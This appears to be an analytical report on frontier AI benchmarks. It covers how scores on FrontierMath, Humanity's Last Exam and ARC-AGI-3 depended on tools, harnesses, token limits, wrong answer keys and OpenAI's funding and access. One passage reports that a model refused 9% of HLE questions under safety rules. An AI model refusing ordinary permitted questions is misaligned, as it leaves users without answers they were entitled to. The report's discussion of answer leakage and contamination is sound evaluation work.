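The records for Tier 4 are better. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in January 2026, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March, but only one for the first time, so its record score came mostly from greater reliability. By then models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once, so the 36 that Fable 5 solved in June must include at least 16 that no model had solved by March. Epoch AI corrected no more than twelve of the problems, so at least four of those 16 had not changed.

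Several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems looked at the solutions. Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology, suggested a harder version of his problem after GPT-5.2 Pro solved it, and the model solved that too. Jay Pantone found the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved its new problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. These answers are correct but took less original mathematics than the mathematicians had intended.

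### How long each exam lasted

The next table gives the months from each exam's launch to the first score in the record at or above each mark. "At most" means the date is only an upper limit. The HLE column counts only scores without tools.

| Best score reaches | HLE (from January 2025) | FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (from November 2024) | FrontierMath Tier 4 (from July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 7 | at most 5 | 3 |
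| 25% | at most 7 | at most 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 14 | 16 | 11 (v2) |
| 90% | not reached | more than 19 (v2) | 14 (v2) |

The top score on FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 reached 25% after a month, if we count OpenAI's own result for o3. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) reached 50% after 14 months, or after 17 if we count only independent tests.

Scores passed all four marks fastest on Tier 4, but it isn't necessarily the easiest exam, because it came out eight months after Tiers 1-3, when models were already much better. Scores reached 50% on both HLE and Tiers 1-3 in March 2026, and had passed 50% on Tier 4 by June.

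Scores on Tier 4 took six months to reach 25% and only eight more to pass 90%, even though the last problems should be the hardest. Correcting the errors in the problems explains part of this, since no model could reach 90% while so many problems were wrong.

### Why the mathematics exam ran out first

The correction probably also explains much of why FrontierMath scores pulled ahead of HLE scores. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored the same on HLE and on Tiers 1-3. Seven months later, Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1-3, but 53% on HLE in Artificial Analysis' test and 63.8% with tools. Models may already have been better at FrontierMath's problems than at HLE's in 2025, and the errors in v1 may have hidden the difference. HLE's organisers had removed errors too, but their programme for reporting them ended in March 2025, when the best models could still answer few of the questions.

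Errors cannot explain everything, because the two exams also rank the models differently. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4, well ahead of Fable 5.1's 87.8%. On HLE with tools, it scores 57.2%, the lowest of the four models listed, while Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. A wrong answer key usually makes every good model lose the same point, so it would not reverse their order. The exams must be measuring partly different abilities, which developers have not improved equally.

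OpenAI seems to have gained most in mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Astra scores 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. In May 2026, Epoch AI had found that Claude models tended to do worse in mathematics than their overall scores suggested, though the gap seemed to be narrowing.

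Mathematics is also convenient for training because, as Epoch AI points out, a computer can check the answers automatically. A developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward each right answer, which is much harder for Hebrew phonology or the history of ballet. Since 41% of HLE is mathematics, this training should also raise HLE scores, but only up to a point. A model that got 95% of the mathematics questions right would still need to get about 60% of the others right to match Fable 5.2's score of 74%.

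Many of those other questions depend on obscure facts, and longer reasoning does not help much if a model has never learned the fact. Larger models tend to know more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes a strong link between size and accuracy on a factual recall test among models with published weights. If HLE works the same way, raising its scores takes larger and more expensive models. Web search and other tools added only eight points to Mythos Preview's score, even though search should make up for some missing knowledge. HLE's organisers had removed the questions that were easy to look up.

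Safety rules lower some HLE scores too. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis' test, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Even if Opus 4.8 got them all wrong and Fable 5 would have got them all right, Fable 5 would have scored 62% without the refusals, 25 points below its result on Tiers 1-3.

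## How test conditions changed the scores

A model can get very different scores on the same exam when the test conditions change. Test conditions are everything besides the model that affects a score, including the testing software, the tools the model can use, how long it may reason, and the grader. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one set of puzzles, but 99.9% when the testing software let it keep more of its own reasoning.

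### Tools on Humanity's Last Exam

Letting a model search the web and run code usually adds about 8 to 17 points to its HLE score:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 35.2% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 45.8% | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August 2026) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17 |

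The Grok 4 figures appear in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). HLE's organisers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and the models' developers tested them with tools, so part of the gain may come from the change of tester.

Some developers report scores only for the 2,158 questions without images, and these scores tend to be higher. The video-call company Zoom lists text-only and full-exam scores separately in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 55.5% on the text-only questions and 54.0% on all 2,500. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that uses more computation, scores 50.7% and 44.4%, so it is about five points behind Kimi K2.6 on the text-only questions and about ten points behind on the full exam. If both of Grok 4 Heavy's scores come from the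 same run, it got about 1,094 text-only questions right and 1,110 right overall, which leaves 16 correct answers on the 342 questions with images, or about 5%. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.6 got about 45% of them right.

Web search causes a further problem on HLE, because the questions and answers are public. Search is meant to supply facts a model is missing, but the model may find the published answer instead. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, looked for such leaks in the logs of Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba system that searches the web over many steps. On 149 medical questions from HLE, the system got 23 right without search (15.4%) and 37 with it (24.8%). Another AI model checked the web pages the system had read and found leaked answers in only three cases. Leaks can therefore explain at most three of the 14 extra correct answers, unless the checker missed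 some. On another medical exam, the checker caught 83% of the leaks that people had labelled by hand.

Wang and colleagues put the inflation of HLE scores higher, at up to 4 points. This seems to be the difference between the system's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where its searches turned up no links to test collections or exam sites. But it scored 27.3% on questions where it found such links and read neither the question nor the answer there, so the two groups of questions may simply differ in difficulty.

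The problem is much bigger on older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, the system came across the answer for almost a quarter of the questions, and it got more than 95% of those right. The same could happen to HLE as copies of its questions spread. Many developers block some websites during the test. On its leaderboard, Zoom marks the developers that mention doing this and warns that blocking only Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI test sets, is not enough.

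A web search should not turn up the answers to FrontierMath problems. With search, ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in Tiers 1-3 in a single attempt, slightly less than GPT-5 did without it. Over 16 attempts, ChatGPT Agent solved 49% at least once, compared with 45% for GPT-5. Epoch AI expects search to help because some problems require adapting obscure results.

### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores

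In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3 on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI got about 10% for the released model in April 2025, as Crouse reported. The gap was wider for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported a provisional first-attempt score of more than 32% when it told the model to use Python, and more than 28% on the hardest problems. Epoch AI got 11% for o3-mini. No model scored above 32% in Epoch AI's tests until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

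A different selection of problems, which Epoch AI suggested as one possible cause, cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. For o3-mini, a score of 32% on the early set would mean about 58 solved problems. Epoch AI moved ten problems into a public sample, so at least 48 of the 58 should have remained in the later set, assuming Epoch AI otherwise only added problems. Solving only those 48 would have given o3-mini a score of about 17% on the later set.

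ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI also confirmed the o3 it released was not the version from December. ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, had tested the December version itself. In a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, it said that all the released versions ran at smaller "compute tiers" than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse than the December version on ARC Prize's puzzles.

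More computation can raise a model's score considerably. The December version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of ARC Prize's tests, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI read o3-mini's reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long, with the model debating with itself and catching its own errors fairly well. OpenAI's scores may well have been accurate, but Glazer was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance out of the model.

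### Token limits and failed requests

Epoch AI's own scores also changed when it raised the token limit. In its standard test, GPT-5 could use 100,000 tokens per problem and solved 25% of Tiers 1-3. When Greg Burnham raised the limit to a million, GPT-5 solved 29%. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so solving all of those would explain at most three of the four points. The rest could be chance. GPT-5 may also have stopped early on other problems to stay within the old limit, since Epoch AI's instructions state the limit.

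Reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model thinks, had a smaller effect. Burnham had meant to run GPT-5 at high effort, but a bug set it to medium. At high effort with the old limit, GPT-5 scored 27%.

Technical errors can lower a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to mark these wrong. Grok 4's official score was 2%, or one problem. Without the errors, it could have scored as high as 19%, though probably much closer to 2%. Gemini 3 Pro lost three Tier 4 problems in the same way, so its score of 19% could have been as high as 25%.

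### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example comes from a test that requires no expert knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do, the goal and how to reach it, over several levels that build on one another. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

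Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with those people:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores nothing. To save money, the Foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, when finishing the level would earn it only about 4%.

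A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical person who finishes the levels, and many people don't finish them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The Foundation tested all models with the same simple harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The harness offered no tools and told the model little more than that it was playing a game and should win. The Foundation kept it simple because a high score with a more elaborate harness could be due more to the people who designed the harness than to the model. It had hired researchers to build more elaborate harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses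 on the other public games. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the simple harness was making its models forget. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and short notes. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

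The Foundation's objection to specially built harnesses does not really apply to these settings, because OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products and they contain no advice about the games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. But a model could write notes for later moves in its visible reply, which the simple harness kept, and an AI with truly general abilities might be expected to do that.

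When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the Foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. It calls its own software the Standard harness and the version with the developer's memory features the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
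| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. It could also be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run.

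ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, in which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize considers Astra's results a major milestone, noting that with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

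OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote said that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, while Sol's score came from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage had mixed the two harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. Under the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points, which is more than OpenAI's harness added to Astra's score. OpenAI's settings also brought Sol to only 38.3%, though on the public games.

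By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *Results* gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Eight months earlier, the leading models had all scored below 1%. Now models from three companies were so close to the maximum that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

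### Before comparing two scores

Two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions, and an exam's name alone does not show whether they did. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full HLE among its old tests and instead uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions that models answer once, without tools. Scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with scores on all 2,500 questions.

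"With tools" can also mean different things. Fable 5.2 is 17 points ahead of Astra on HLE with tools, but each company tested its own model, so some of the gap may come from differences in the tools or in how each company blocked leaked answers.

A score also depends on whether it comes from one run or is the best of several. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort setting. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, that was the highest of six scores between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the differences among them could be mostly luck.

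Published scores may also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score had changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. On the 41 private problems of Tier 4, the highest and lowest of these scores differ by four problems. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run.

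The safest comparison is between models that one independent tester has run under the same conditions, though those conditions may still suit one model better than another. For example, the Standard harness deleted every model's private reasoning, which does more harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning.

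## How many of the answer keys were wrong

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. For HLE, estimates run from about 15% of the whole exam to 29% of its chemistry and biology questions, depending on who checked and what they counted as an error. So for most of the time people were quoting scores on these exams, a perfect model could not have come close to 100% on either.

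### What a wrong key does to a score

Even a perfect model loses the point on every question whose answer key is wrong. It can also lose the point when a question is worded incorrectly, because the key is for the question the writer meant to ask rather than the one on the exam.

A less than perfect model can also gain from a wrong key, if it makes the same mistake as the writer:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

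Here e is the share of questions with wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the rest. If e is 20%, a model that gets 90% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 72%. A model that gets only 85% of the sound questions right but matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 74%, so the weaker model scores higher.

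One HLE question shows how this can happen. It asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable once punctured in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, read the American standard the question's writer had cited. It concluded that the one-hour limit covers only vials, and that staff must use an ampule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a slide presentation that is easy to misread as applying the one-hour limit to ampules, and suspects this caused the mistake. AI research tools often find the same slides, give the same answer and are marked correct.

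A model that has memorised the published answers will match the wrong ones too, so a score higher than correct answers alone could earn is a sign of contamination.

### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse came across the ampule question in July 2025, while checking HLE's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It had an AI agent called Crow and independent experts compare the answers with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse itself put the contradicted share at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

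Some of these questions look hard to defend. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

But a conflict with published papers does not prove that a key is wrong. HLE's organisers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. For some multiple-choice questions, the correct answer is only the most plausible of the options. In their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, the organisers had several experts check each question and found a disagreement rate of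 about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question to which at least one expert objected. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of information needed to confirm an answer, such as a decades-old paper.

This is a reasonable argument for using several reviewers. The point about private experiments is weaker, because HLE's rules required answers that experts in the field accept. If the evidence for an answer exists only in the writer's laboratory, nobody else can tell whether the key is right.

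The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole. Before the release, they had students solve 200 questions in full, then discussed every suspected error with the student and the question's writer until they all agreed. They used the results to identify risky kinds of question, such as those that relied on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. The 15.4% comes from a second round with 200 new questions, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Having the writers help settle disputes may also have lowered the figure, though they sometimes had knowledge that the students lacked.

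Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on HLE. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

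Only 27% of HLE therefore passed unchanged, but this does not mean the other 73% had wrong keys. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues also limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where other experts can confirm an answer. They put most of the doubtful humanities questions in the uncertain group.

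Their model tests allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across all the text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the total. This calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models compared, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

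Some of these changes were to wording rather than wrong answers. In computer science, almost all the wording faults were problems of notation or terminology. Faulty answers were usually just incorrect. This was the most common fault in all five subjects, and it accounted for 97% of the faults in answers in biology and medicine. One medical key, for example, attributed a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements to damage to the wrong part of the brain.

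Other corrections are more debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. It asks how often the first model should accept a draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because drafting and checking run slightly different calculations on the chip and so produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate, but the question's writer may well have been thinking of real hardware.

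The repairs may also have favoured the models' own answers, since models helped to propose them. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions but 29% on the text-only exam as a whole. This could mean that the experts moved some keys towards the models' answers. It could equally be a result of HLE's original filter, which let in easy questions if their keys were wrong.

Correcting the errors left the ranking of the seven models unchanged apart from one tie. The errors had made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because some of its confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

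These errors limit the score a perfect model could get on HLE, but the exact limit is uncertain. If correct answers were marked wrong on 26% of the questions, a perfect model would score 74%. Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored 74.2% with tools and is unlikely to be perfect, so the limit is probably higher. Claude Opus 4.6 got credit on 20% of the faulty questions before the repairs. If a perfect model did equally well on them, it would score about 79%. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% implies a limit of about 85%.

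Once models approach this limit, the organisers plan to move researchers to HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep updating with corrections and new questions. Artificial Analysis already uses HLE-Diamond instead of the full exam. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, which makes it easier to check than the full exam. It counts for 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Zhai and colleagues passed only 668 questions unchanged, so if HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions all come from the public exam, they revised or could not confirm at least 332 of them, although in some cases only the explanation was at fault.

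### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's makers expected far fewer errors. Before Besiroglu and colleagues announced the exam in 2024, they had a random sample of its problems reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 needed correction. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet, and promised more review and larger rewards for finding errors. Epoch AI later estimated the error rate at 7%.

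In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems. In one, the marking script was wrong, and regrading the old answers showed that five model versions had solved it. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Epoch AI also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one the writer intended.

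On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Mathematicians then checked the problems, and a month later Epoch AI released the corrected exam. The changes appear in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
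| Tiers 1-3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final share was about eight times the first estimate. Errors were slightly less common in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1-3, but harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1-3.

The old FrontierMath's 42% error rate was almost four times that of ImageNet, where 11% of labels are wrong by the relabelling that Guo used. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) describes the two rates as comparable, but Epoch AI made that comparison in 2024, about its estimate of 1 in 20.

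If every one of these errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 57% on the old Tiers 1-3 and 62% on the old Tier 4. The true limits were probably somewhat higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer. Even so, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 52.4% on Tiers 1-3 in April 2026, may have solved nearly all the problems that had correct answer keys.

Epoch AI reports that the ranking of the models stayed similar on v2. This would be expected if most of the errors had made all the strong models lose the same points.

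### One model before and after the correction

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and reported that it scored 39.6% on the old Tier 4. In June, Digital Applied listed the same model at 78.0% on the corrected version, taking the figure from LM Council, a website that collects scores. These scores correspond to 19 of the 48 private problems in the old version and 32 of the 41 in the corrected one.

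At least a small part of this 38-point rise must have a cause other than the correction, even under the most generous assumptions. If the model had failed all seven of the removed problems, it would have solved 19 of the remaining 41, or 46%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems in their old form and solved every one afterwards, it would have reached 31 out of 41, or 76%, which is one problem fewer than it actually solved.

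The generous assumption is also rather unlikely. If all 19 problems that GPT-5.5 Pro solved in April were among the 29 that Epoch AI left unchanged, it solved 66% of those 29. At the same rate, it would solve about eight of the 12 corrected problems, not all of them, and finish with 27 out of 41. The correction would then explain 26 of the 38 points, leaving 12 points, or five problems, unexplained.

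Different test conditions may explain some of that gap. OpenAI ran the first test itself. The June scores came from Epoch AI's standard software with the models at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Chance probably also played a part, but repeated runs alone could hardly have doubled the score. When Epoch AI ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten more times on the old Tier 4, the share of problems it solved at least once was only 38%.

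The same calculation for two other systems gives different results. One is Google's AI co-mathematician, whose scores also come from Digital Applied:

| System | Solved on v1 (of 48) | Most the correction could explain on v2 (of 41) | Solved on v2 (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 | 31 | 32 |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 | 35 | 31 |

The correction could explain all of the AI co-mathematician's rise, even though it ran without the usual limits on computation in the first test. GPT-5 Pro was too weak to benefit much from the correction.

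The corrections to Tiers 1-3 are enough to explain the whole rise in GPT-5.5 Pro's score, from 52.4% (152 of the 290 private problems) to 87.7% (about 250 of 285). The model was credited with 98 more problems, and Epoch AI had corrected up to 123.

### Why reviewers missed so many errors

HLE's reviewers had only a few minutes per question and did not have to confirm the answers. FrontierMath's reviewers did have to confirm them, but a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a full check can take almost as long as solving the problem from scratch. Reviewers may be tempted to read through the writer's solution instead and see whether each step looks right, which can easily miss a small slip. Epoch AI describes the errors as "small but critical".

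Bad luck in choosing the sample is unlikely to explain the low estimate in 2024. If 42% of the problems were already faulty and the second reviewers flagged only 5%, they caught about one error in eight.

A model, by contrast, can attempt every problem from scratch as many times as anyone will pay for. But its answers only help to find errors if it can solve most of the problems whose keys are right. If 42 of 100 problems had wrong keys, the best models of November 2024 would have solved about one of the other 58. They would have disagreed with the key on 99 problems, and only 42% of those would have had wrong keys, which is no better than picking problems at random. A model that could solve 90% of the 58 would disagree with the key on about 48 problems. Of those, 42, or 88%, would have wrong keys, so mathematicians could spend their time on those 48.

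When models disagree with an answer key, that is only a reason to check the question again. Zhai and colleagues sent a question back to their experts if several strong models kept failing it, but they did not accept a key as correct just because the models agreed with it. They also found that models tend to state lower confidence when a question is badly worded. After the experts fixed the wording, the models' stated confidence in their answers to those questions rose by 2 to 11 points on average.

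This kind of search misses any error that the models share with the writer. Later scores put a rough upper limit on how many other errors remain. GPT-6 Astra matched the key on 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4, so at most one of those keys is still wrong, unless Astra repeated a writer's mistake or had learned the stored answers. By the same reasoning, up to about 6% of the keys could be wrong on Tiers 1-3, where the best score is reportedly about 94%, and up to 26% on HLE.

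## Who paid for the exams and who could see the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owned its problems and could read most of the solutions. The public learned this only after the company had announced a record score on it. Figures Epoch AI has published since then show no clear sign that OpenAI's models benefited, but the held-out sets are too small to rule out a moderate advantage. Every developer can see HLE's questions and answers, and one of its two makers has sold training data to companies whose models are tested on it.

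### How OpenAI's role became public

The main source is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement from January 2025. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the exam and later commissioned the harder ones.

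The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI in public. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only in time for 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and the model's score of about 25% on the benchmark. That day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper, which The Decoder quotes: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch AI did not say in that line that OpenAI owned the problems.

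In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been kept informed. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. The article also reports that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that AGI is close, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

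The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence. Many contributors were never told that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although Epoch AI acknowledged in its statement that it had always been free to tell them this as long as it didn't name the company.

### What OpenAI could see

In January 2025 OpenAI had every commissioned problem and its solution, except for a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the exam at any time, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test them.

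The agreement about training was only verbal. Besiroglu described it as a promise that OpenAI would not use the materials "in model training", which did not mention testing unfinished models on them. When Meyer wrote, OpenAI had not told Fortune whether it had used its access in training o3. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then said on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This assurance is much broader than the verbal agreement, but it covers only those two models.

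Besiroglu's apology also cited a safeguard, a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen and that let Epoch AI check models independently. But this set was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time as the apology that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on "the holdout set we are developing". Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its full statement.

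Glazer had promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems and that the test would be "airtight", according to Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal. But under the terms in Epoch AI's statement, OpenAI would own these problems too and would receive their text but not their solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this was hardly a held-out set. He argued that if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay others, or even the people who wrote them, to do the same.

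Romer was right about this weakness, though there is no evidence that OpenAI exploited it. He also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. Epoch AI tested the released model three months later and published a score less than half of OpenAI's.

By March 2026, access was more restricted for the hardest problems, those in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could read all 290 private problems in Tiers 1-3 and the solutions to 237 of them, but neither the text nor the solutions of the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. Romer's objection therefore still applies to Tiers 1-3 but not to Tier 4.

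Epoch AI must send even completely withheld problems to a developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. DeepSeek-V3.2's weights are public, so Epoch AI could run that model on another company's servers instead, which it did for "data security". It has no such option for GPT or Gemini models, so it depends on their developers not to collect the problems from their logs.

OpenAI remained involved after the original commission. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients, includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI in 2026. The audit may well be connected with the review that led to the corrected exam in June, but the list gives only a project name and a year. In its description of the corrected exam, Epoch AI still says that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it.

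### The complaints, and the case for industry money

The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most assumed that only Epoch AI would use them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post from the same month, puts their pay at roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem and suggests that a number of them might have refused if they had known who was paying. Some were worried about the dangers of AI and would not have wanted to help one company build stronger models.

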